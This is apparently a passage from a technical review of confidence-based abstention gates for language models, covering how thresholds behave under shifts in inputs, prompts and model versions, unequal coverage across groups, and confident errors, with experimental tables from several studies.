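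The study used three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. At *TruthRL*'s coverage, the average rejection precision of a gate on the original model depended on its score:

| Who decides to abstain | Rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Gate using average token probability | 59.5% |
| Gate using P(True) | 74.8% |
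| Gate using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| *TruthRL* model | 84.3% |

The trained model was therefore no better than a gate with a good score at choosing what to withhold. It still had lower risk, because $G_{\text{ans}}$ averaged 5.1 percentage points. This split is limited because it scores every abstention based on the original model's answer. If training taught the model the right answer and it abstained anyway, the abstention still counts as correct.

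If the advantage comes from better answers, an operator could train the model only to answer well and leave abstention to a gate. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". Training rewards a right answer with +1 and anything else with −1, and the gate scores the trained model's answers. The table gives the average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model, using a probe to produce the scores. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to label its answers as sure or unsure, and UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that varies the credit for abstention.

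| Method compared | Its own risk | Gate on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| *TruthRL*, three rewards | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Even an ordinary gate on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO on average. TAPS had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than *TruthRL* and won 17 of their 27 comparisons. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, on which TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, TAPS won eight of eighteen comparisons and its mean risk was 0.30 points higher. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they repeat nine combinations of model and question set with three rewards. It is safer to conclude that TAPS roughly matches *TruthRL* and keeps coverage adjustable.

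Training for accuracy can damage the scores that the gate relies on. The training raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often lowered the AUROC of token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy, especially on the Llama model. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who updates the model but keeps an old probe would lose that benefit.

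Adding a gate to a *TruthRL* model can only lower coverage further, because the gate has no answer to release for questions the model refused. With Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, so training to abstain may still help there.

All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters giving short factual answers without search. Whether it holds for much larger models, long texts or software agents is an open question. Terven and colleagues reached a compatible result with Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, using a second copy of the model trained to judge answers gave 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated P(True) gate. Their attempts to train the answering model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, but each used only 504 questions, too few to rule one out.

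### Stopping before the answer is finished

The stopping rule in *Knowing When to Quit* compares a reasoning model's expected reward with the value of the fallback while the model is still writing. The rule depends on the probability that the final answer will be right, which a small network estimates at every token from the model's activations. To train the network, the researchers let the model finish its solutions, then labeled every token in a solution by whether its final answer was right.

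On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 solved 16% without abstention. When each method abstained on 90% of the problems, the method that can stop midway through a solution was right on 64% of the problems it finished, compared with 34% for the alternatives. For Qwen2.5, which solved 43% without abstention, the figures were 91% and 75%. At 90% abstention, stopping midway saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. At 10% abstention, it saved 63% to 86% as many.

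The rule can stop too soon, even with perfect estimates. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.3 and a solution has a 25% chance of success, but the next few lines will settle whether its approach works. Stopping now earns 0.3. Continuing, and stopping only if the approach fails, earns $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.3=0.475$ on average. The rule misses this gain because it compares the current 25% with the fallback and leaves out the option of stopping later. In the paper's theory, a single check at a fixed position can do better than the rule if poor solutions often recover before that point. An operator would have to weigh the solutions lost by stopping early against the computation saved. Relaxing the threshold afterwards does not recover them unless the system runs the model again.

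## When inputs change and the threshold stays

A gate can release far more errors than its operator expects even when the model, the score and the threshold stay the same. Suppose the gate on a company's chatbot releases answers to 90% of easy questions, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It releases answers to 50% of hard questions, and 20% of those are wrong. When the operator chooses the threshold, 80% of the questions are easy. Later the company publishes a help page that answers most of the easy questions, and their share of the questions the chatbot receives falls to 30%.

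| Per 1,000 questions | 80% easy, 20% hard | 30% easy, 70% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: released / wrong | 720 / 14.4 | 270 / 5.4 |
| Hard: released / wrong | 100 / 20 | 350 / 70 |
| Coverage | 82% | 62% |
| Selective risk | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The gate treats each kind of question exactly as before, but hard questions now account for 56% of the released answers instead of 12%. In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the questions and has coverage $c_g$ and selective risk $r_g$, then

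$$R=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,c_g\,r_g}{\sum_g w_g\,c_g}.$$

A small change in the mix of questions is enough to break a tight limit. This gate exceeds a 5% limit once hard questions rise from 20% to more than 26% of the total.

Coverage fell in this example but rose in the earlier one, where questions like number 3 became more common. Selective risk rose in both, so an operator cannot tell from a change in coverage whether risk has risen or fallen. Lowering the threshold here to bring coverage back to 82% would release more doubtful answers and probably increase the risk further.

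### Which thresholds survive a new mix

The help page caused a covariate shift if each question's correctness probability stayed the same. Chow's cost threshold survives such a shift if the score equals the true correctness probability $p(x)$ of every input. With an error cost $C$ and an abstention cost $A$, the rule's average cost when inputs have frequencies $Q(x)$ is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\min\{(1-p(x))\,C,\;A\}.$$

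The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each input separately, and the input frequencies only determine each input's weight in the average. No other gate can have a lower average loss, whatever the frequencies are. Every released answer has an error probability below $A/C$, so the selective risk stays below $A/C$ under any mix of inputs. The average loss may still rise if harder questions become more common, because they have a higher expected loss even under the best rule.

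A score that merely falls on the correct side of the threshold for every input is just as robust, because that is all Chow's rule requires. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) also makes this point.

Calibration on average gives no such protection. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% right, while the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error is zero. Suppose an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 2.5. The threshold is then 0.75, so the gate releases every answer, at an average cost of 2. If the questions that cause this confusion grow to half of the total, the scores stay at 0.8 and the gate still releases everything, but the average cost rises to 5, twice the cost of withholding every answer. If the model had scored each answer with its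 true probability of being correct, which is 0 for these questions and 1 for the others, the gate would have released no errors before or after the shift.

Multicalibration lies between these two cases. A score that is calibrated both within the time questions and within the rest stays reliable when the proportions of the two groups change, but not necessarily when the mix of questions within a group changes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves more generally that the guarantee carries over to a new population if the functions that define the groups can closely describe how much more or less common each input has become. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that this is harder when the relation between input and answer changes, because no single predictor is then best for every population.

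A threshold chosen to meet a risk or coverage target can miss it when the mix of inputs changes, even if the probabilities are exact. Suppose easy questions have a 2% error probability and score 0.98, while hard ones have a 20% error probability and score 0.80. If 80% of questions are easy, a threshold of 0.80 releases everything at a selective risk of 5.6%, which meets a 10% limit. If only 30% are easy, the risk rises to 14.6%. A threshold of 0.90, chosen for 80% coverage, then covers 30%. Yet if an error costs 10 and withholding costs 2.5, releasing everything is the best policy under both mixes, because Chow's rule depends on the costs and each input's own error probability rather than on an average over inputs.

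An operator who knew the exact error probabilities could keep risk at or below a limit $r^*$ under any covariate shift by releasing only answers with an error probability of at most $r^*$. This would lower coverage. In the earlier example, where error probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, limiting the average risk to 10% allowed 40% coverage, but limiting every answer's risk to 10% would allow only 20%.

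### A harder mix of science questions

No one has exact probabilities for a language model, so experiments have to measure how much a shift matters in practice. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small models on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. They used the probability of the chosen option as the score. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions into a holdout half and a test half, and chose the most lenient threshold whose binomial bound met a 10% error limit at 95% confidence. They counted a violation whenever more than 10% of the released test answers were wrong.

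To create a shift, they divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds. The holdout set had equal numbers of each, while the test set was 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard.

| Model | Violations without shift | Violations with harder mix | Average selective risk with harder mix | Violations with a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 8.6% | 0% |
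| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 5.1% | 11% |

The average risk was still just within the limit, although Salem and colleagues call the 47% a catastrophic failure. A gate whose risk averages 9.9% will exceed 10% in about half of all trials, often by only a little. The shift removed the safety margin, and with it the 95% confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports a similar result. Its thresholds, set mainly on unshifted data, broke a 10% limit in 6 of 27 tests under shift, although the average risk was 6.2%. Five of the six violations came from one of the three random seeds.

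The main experiment was partly circular because it defined "hard" as a low score from the same model that the gate was judging. The researchers therefore repeated it with difficulty defined by a different model's score. Violations fell from 47% to 31% for Qwen but rose from 32% to 36% for Llama and from 15% to 39% for Gemma. A plausible explanation for Gemma's rise is that its gate released only about 29% of the answers, nearly all of which must have come from the third with Gemma's own highest scores. Making that third rarer lowers coverage but hardly changes the mix of answers released. When another model defines difficulty, the released answers include some to hard questions, and the shift makes those more common.

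Moving between the extremes had a larger effect. With difficulty again defined by another model, Qwen had a selective risk of 23.3% on hard questions when its threshold was set only on easy ones. A threshold set on hard questions released no answers to easy ones, although a threshold set on easy questions would have released all of them, with 0.8% wrong.

### What separate thresholds cost

Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group removed the violations for Qwen and Llama, as the table shows. When another model defined difficulty, the violation rates were 2%, 2% and 7%. Separate thresholds work because each depends only on questions from its own group, so the proportions of the groups no longer matter.

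The researchers' full method, HG-CRC, adds a fallback: an answer that does not pass its group's threshold is compared with a second threshold for the questions that the groups left unanswered. The method also divides the permitted failure probability among all the thresholds. Without any shift, it had no violations for Qwen and Llama and 3% for Gemma, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma. The paper calls this drop modest, but the method withholds almost half of the answers that Qwen's original gate would have released. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, it released nothing from Qwen or Gemma and about 3% of Llama's answers.

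Lower coverage also explains most of the improvement. When the researchers tightened a single threshold until its coverage matched HG-CRC's, the worst group exceeded 10% in nearly the same share of trials under both methods, so a strict single threshold would have protected the hard questions about as well. For Qwen under the harder mix, the share was 1.0% for each. The only clear difference was for Gemma under that mix, with 8.6% for the single threshold and 5.4% for HG-CRC. The group method is still useful because it finds a safe coverage from labelled data, whereas the researchers set the matched threshold using the coverage HG-CRC had already found.

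### An 11% violation rate without any shift

Even without a shift, Qwen's gate exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, about twice the 5% the method was supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a small holdout set, which makes the binomial bound loose. That can't be the reason, because a loose bound overstates the risk, which leads to stricter thresholds and fewer violations.

One likely cause is the threshold search, which tests 100 thresholds, each at the full 5% level, and picks the most lenient one that passes, even if stricter ones have failed. It uses neither a Bonferroni correction nor ordered testing to protect against false passes.

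Chance differences between the holdout and test halves could also account for much of the excess in violations. Each test half has about 586 questions, of which Qwen's gate releases about 498. A threshold that releases 498 holdout answers passes if at most 38 are wrong, and the trial counts as a violation if at least 50 of the released test answers are wrong. A threshold with 38 errors in the holdout half and 50 in the test half has 88 errors among 996 answers, or 8.8%, which is within the limit. For a threshold with exactly 88 errors in total, a random split produces such a violation about 11% of the time. This is close to the observed rate, but partly by luck, since the threshold varies from trial to trial.

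The published results don't show how much each cause contributed. Halving the permitted failure probability reduced violations to 5.4% and lowered coverage by only two points, which is consistent with either cause. The same noise affects the results under shift, so the rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence of the shift's effect than the 47% alone.

### A new prompt for the same questions

Changing the prompt alters the model's answers and scores but not the questions. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the probability of answering each question correctly can change. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with a default prompt, then switched to a step-by-step reasoning prompt. Each cell gives selective risk and coverage.

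| Model | Default prompt | Reasoning prompt, old threshold | Reasoning prompt, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3% / 87% | 20.3% / 67% | 6.7% / 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% / 73% | 4.3% / 53% | 7.5% / 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.3% / 52% | 4.8% / 35% | 7.1% / 46% |

Coverage fell for all three models, while risk nearly tripled for Qwen and fell for the other two. A dashboard showing only coverage would have looked much the same for all three. Choosing a new threshold on answers from the new prompt brought the risk back to about 7%. This cut Qwen's coverage almost in half again, but recovered some of the lost coverage for Llama and Gemma.

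According to the paper, reasoning spreads Qwen's probability over more options, so the old threshold is too lenient. Lower scores explain the fall in coverage but not the rise in risk. If the prompt had only lowered the scores, the old threshold would have acted like a stricter one and released only the safest answers. Answers with a given score must also have become less reliable. For Llama and Gemma, the paper suggests that reasoning moved probability towards the right answer. That would normally raise scores and coverage, but coverage fell by 20 and 17 points.

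A prompt in a formal academic style had a smaller effect. With the old threshold, risk was 7.8% for Qwen, 6.2% for Gemma and 9.9% for Llama, which was only just within the limit.

The score can change even if the answer does not. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and measured their average token probability after different prompts. Over five models and four sets of questions, this probability averaged 0.149 when only the question came before the answer and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Almost any threshold between those values would release very different shares of the answers in the two cases. The ranking of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76, so adjusting the threshold could not make the two cases equivalent. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt, and moving the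 marker "Answer:" from one turn to the next had little effect.

Other changes to the prompt also affect stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to prompts raised models' stated confidence and weakened its relation to their token probabilities. An operator who adds a friendly sentence to a system prompt might therefore raise coverage by accident. Simple rewording seems less dangerous, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the wording or the confidence scale changed, though less so for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

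### A threshold from another set of questions

Operators who lack labels for their own questions may borrow a threshold from a public benchmark. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro and used them on ARC-Challenge. With the borrowed threshold, Llama's gate released 29% of its answers, compared with 70% with a threshold set on ARC-Challenge itself. The gates for Qwen and Gemma released no answers with their borrowed thresholds.

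The researchers attribute the two zeros to a large shift in the scores, but a simpler explanation is that there was no threshold to transfer. Both models got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and the method found no threshold for them that met a 10% limit even on MMLU-Pro. A transfer between two sets of open questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, also gave zero coverage for every strategy. But 500 labels from TriviaQA itself gave zero too, so we can learn little about transfer from that experiment. Llama's result is more informative, because the borrowed threshold met the limit but withheld more answers than necessary.

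Llama's coverage rose quickly with labels from the new questions. Twenty-five labelled ARC-Challenge questions were too few for the binomial bound, so the gate could not release any answers. Coverage was 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

Some thresholds transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and applied them to FactScore, which measures the same kind of accuracy. The trade-off between risk and coverage got worse, but the risk stayed broadly near its targets. In contrast, Brom's English thresholds mostly failed in other locales. Time alone can also make a threshold fail. In *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of models that detect security flaws in code, a threshold chosen in one period became unusable in another, although the scores still ranked the code better than chance.

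### Updates, documents and sampling settings

Replacing the model invalidates a threshold even if both models are equally good, because their scores are spread differently over the scale. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained several models to decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Two models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, interrupted at 3.5% and 3.6% of the pauses where no hint was needed, with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.24. Switching from one to the other without changing the threshold would change how often the assistant speaks.

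Fine-tuning does not consistently improve or worsen the calibration of confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of score, dataset and model, and calibration improved in 104. The best-performing score also changed with the number of passes through the training data.

Some gates use another language model's rating as the score, so updating the rater matters as much as updating the model that answers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked versions of Claude to review research papers. Under one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Several changes to the prompts moved each model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between the versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

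A new threshold can correct only some of these changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, and a higher threshold can offset that shift. But 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed, and no threshold can restore the old ranking. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each. Any threshold on its scores would release almost everything or almost nothing. Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 calls, before trusting a new version.

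Operators may not know that an update has happened. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run in May 2026 and again in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that was strong in all eight May runs was absent from all eight in June, and the paper concludes that the supplier changed the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and the cause could also lie elsewhere in the service. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that tests of hosted models cannot separate a change in the weights from a change in the software that runs them. Either change could alter the scores that a gate compares with its threshold.

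After an update, the new model's confidence is also a weak predictor of which problems it gets wrong that the old model had solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measured how well that confidence separated these failures from the problems both models solved. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks.

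If a system retrieves documents, they are part of its input, so a change to the document collection can make an answer wrong even when the user's question stays the same. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the retrieved text does not contain enough information. False text is more dangerous than missing text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four that had no answer. Instructions to abstain did not protect the small models in the study, because the false passage looked like support.

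Web search may make a model's confidence scores less reliable even when it makes the answers more accurate. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, reports that search raised GPT-5's accuracy on older factual questions from 75.5% to 90.7% but also raised its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence, but a model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.093 on average, so some of the scores must have been too low. An operator therefore can't tell from these figures whether a threshold set before search was added would withhold too many answers or too few.

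Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, makes repeated runs disagree more often. An answer that appeared in nine of ten runs might then appear in only six, and a threshold of 0.8 on agreement would withhold it. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that higher temperatures also lowered average token probabilities, by different amounts for different models. Lowering the temperature instead risks releasing wrong answers. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more high-confidence errors, as measured by semantic entropy, at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. On medical questions, however, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found little change in the quality of semantic entropy between 0.6 and 1.0, except for one DeepSeek model that became less accurate and less calibrated.

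### Unequal risk and unequal coverage

In the chatbot example, the users with hard questions had a selective risk of 20% from the start, but the average of 4.2% hid it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that a gate can widen such gaps. They studied five image and text datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a tube to drain it. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

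In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reducing coverage lowered the worst group's accuracy.

The *margin* explains how this can happen. It equals the confidence if an answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, so a gate with threshold $\tau$ withholds every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The accuracy of the rest is

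$$\frac{\Pr(M\ge\tau)}{\Pr(M\ge\tau)+\Pr(M\le-\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for one group and at −0.25 for the other. Without a gate, the accuracies are 84% and 40%. With $\tau=1$, they are 96% and 32%. The gate removes the middle of each curve, and in the weaker group the remaining tail of wrong answers is larger than the tail of correct ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general shape, a stricter gate helps a group that is right more than half the time and harms one that is right less than half the time. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group, gates improved all the groups, but such training requires group labels.

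The effect also depends on which group a comment mentions. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested a classifier that detects abusive comments. Reducing coverage to 70% lowered its overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75% and closed the error gaps for comments that mentioned Muslims, women or men. But for comments that mentioned white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more at every coverage level.

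Low risk in every group does not make a gate fair either, because the gate may withhold most of one group's answers. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) therefore reports both the worst group's risk and a coverage gap, defined as the overall coverage minus the lowest coverage of any group. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found large coverage gaps between languages. It tested three commercial services on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The services choose from a list of options and return a probability for each option. With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's service handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. No language had a selective risk above 8.2% on any of the services.

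Some of this gap is justified, since the services were less accurate in most other languages. But when a service chose correctly in both English and another language, the gate released the English choice more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. For OpenAI's service, 32% of all Swahili requests had the right choice but still went to a person. That service's calibration error did not differ detectably between English and any other language, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

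Even with a separate threshold for each language, fitted to 5% selective risk, English coverage exceeded the average of the other languages by 17 to 19 points. About half of the fitted thresholds also missed the 5% target on new requests. Ordered testing guards against this, but it needs many labels. With 300 labels per language, Yao and colleagues found a passing threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's service, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

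## When the score no longer separates right from wrong

A new threshold can fix a gate only if wrong answers still tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose a confidence score takes four values, and a chatbot receives 1,000 ordinary questions, 250 at each value. The number of wrong answers at each value, from highest to lowest, is 10, 30, 60 and 100. Now add questions that the model answers by repeating a popular misconception, and suppose these wrong answers all get the highest score. The table gives the selective risk at each threshold.

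| Released | Ordinary questions | With 50 misconceptions | With 200 misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 4% | 20% | 47% |
| Top two scores | 8% | 16% | 34% |
| Top three scores | 13% | 19% | 32% |
| Everything | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

On the ordinary questions, a stricter threshold releases fewer errors, and an operator with a 10% risk limit can release half the answers. With 50 misconceptions, the risk-coverage curve is almost flat. With 200, the strictest threshold has the highest risk. Just 17 misconceptions, under 2% of all questions, are enough that no threshold meets the 10% limit. AUROC barely reveals the problem because it averages over the whole ranking, and the errors responsible are all at the top.

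### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from novelty, which helps to explain such errors. Ambiguity, where several answers are plausible, can come from the input itself or from a model that is too simple, as when a straight line must separate two classes whose true boundary is curved. Novelty can arise because a sensor has broken, someone has built the input to deceive the model, or the world has changed.

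A probability over answers can reveal ambiguity, but it does not measure novelty. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs by their weight $x$ in kilograms:

$$p(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-6)}} .$$

For a 6 kg animal, the probability of "dog" is 0.5, and a gate would withhold the answer. For a 500 kg cow, the probability of "dog" is practically 1 because the cow is far on the dogs' side of the boundary, even though it is also far from every training example.

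The general reason is that how common an input is affects only $p(x)$ in the factorisation $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and a score based on $p(y\mid x)$ omits that factor. The probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1 for every input, whether the training data contained a million similar inputs or none. A language model also computes probabilities for the words of the question, but the usual scores leave them out, and they would be low for odd wording as well as for unfamiliar facts.

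A model can also spread its probability across several correct answers. If a user asks for any prime number below 20, a model could divide its answers evenly among all eight, giving each an agreement score of only 1/8. A gate based on agreement would withhold these answers and release the misconceptions.

Hendrickx and colleagues therefore match the rejector to the problem. A rejector that uses only the input can detect novelty, but detecting ambiguity usually requires information from the predictor.

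### The same wrong answer every time

The repeated errors that Huang and colleagues found are an extreme case, because the researchers resampled only wrong answers that already had a probability of at least 0.95. By their counts, such answers made up 5% to 16% of all errors in five instruction-tuned models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked at errors in general. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical responses in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

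Even if a model repeats only 12% of its errors in every run, this can seriously limit how far a threshold reduces the error rate. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong and repeats 12% of those errors in all ten runs, along with half of its right answers. The answers with full agreement then make up 34.8% of the total, and 14% of them are wrong. The operator cannot set a stricter threshold, because these answers already have the highest possible score. Extra runs would help only with errors that the model sometimes avoids.

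*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example from a medical test in which Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version made the same mistake, but only the tuned version made it consistently. It argues that measuring uncertainty cannot deal with errors that persist whatever the prompt, and that such errors may require better training data or a check against outside sources. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) extends the criticism to methods that read a model's activations without testing how those activations respond to a disturbance.

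Huang and colleagues tried five defences that leave the model unchanged, including a cautious prompt, self-correction and repeated sampling. None removed more than about 8% of the near-certain errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers, and self-correction also spoiled some correct answers. They had more success changing the training. Limiting how far preference optimisation could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers cut Mistral-7B's near-certain errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

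Rare facts are a common source of these errors. On PopQA, errors made with near certainty peaked for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

### Questions without an answer

Even when a question has no right answer, one reply can be far more probable than the rest. Joseph Bonaparte became king of Spain in 1808 but was never king of Portugal. If a user asks when he became king of Portugal, a model could answer "1808" in every run. The score would be high because no other year is nearly as probable.

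*AbstentionBench* has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unknown or outdated answers, and missing details. To make unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. They then measured how often each model abstained when it should. Abstention ranged from almost always on a set of questions with no known answer to almost never on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly affected how often Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained.

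Training for reasoning made matters worse. Two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often than before, and in some cases less often. It sometimes invented the missing facts.

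*AbstentionBench* found that models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. An external score that uses the activations or the written reasoning might therefore do better than the model's own decision. Such a score would need careful testing, because when *AbstentionBench* counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, it also flagged more answerable questions. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models abstain without much of this side effect.

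### Replaced evidence

A system that answers from a document can make a confident error when given the wrong document. Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages or facts supplied to Gemma-2-9B and checked whether its scores changed. In each cell of the table, the first AUROC measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers when the evidence is intact. The second measures how well the score separates inputs with intact evidence from inputs with replaced evidence.

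| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.63 |
| Entropy of the average over five fine-tuned versions | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.77 |
| Lowest probability in any of the five versions | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.78 |

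On TriviaQA and OpenBookQA, the entropy of the first token detected ordinary errors well but was close to chance at detecting replaced evidence. A score that ranks answers well on normal inputs therefore may not respond when the evidence is wrong. High confidence after the replacement isn't always a fault, though, because TriviaQA asks about general knowledge and the model may know the answer without the passage. The CoQA results are more worrying because those questions are about the passage itself. Semantic entropy was zero on most CoQA prompts, and a gate using it still let through answers to most questions after the passage had changed.

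The lowest probability across five versions worked best on this model. Part of its advantage over the first two scores comes from the versions being fine-tuned on the same kind of question, unlike the original model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a different measure of disagreement between the versions did better. Replacing a passage is a milder test than inserting a plausible falsehood.

### Wrong about something the model knows

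A model can even be certain of a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs. When they put an irrelevant introduction before these questions, some of the answers became wrong. In one version of the introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test that they only need to pass.

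The researchers then looked for the threshold that best separated these errors from an equal number of right answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above it, depending on the model, score and question set. Instruction tuning raised the errors' scores. For Mistral-7B with the child's introduction, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while for the instruction-tuned version about a fifth were above 0.9. Gemma-2 was no better with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion.

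These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Among the TriviaQA questions on which Llama made a confident error with at least one introduction, 27% had one with both, compared with under 4% for random selections of its errors. Right answers still generally scored higher than wrong ones, so the scores remained of some use for ranking answers. The percentages are also shares of the errors, which were fairly rare, and the introductions were meant to provoke them.

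### Confidence learned on mathematics

Training that improves a model's confidence estimates on one kind of question may not improve them on others. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward compared the first number with the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. The table gives ECE and AUROC for the second number on mathematics and on three kinds of question not in the training set: difficult science (GPQA), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

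| Test | 7 billion parameters, before | After | 30 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.248 / 0.626 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 / 0.592 | 0.296 / 0.669 | 0.887 / 0.583 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

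On TriviaQA, the ranking was at least as good as on mathematics, though calibration was worse. On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC did not improve, so a gate would have been no better at selecting which answers to release.

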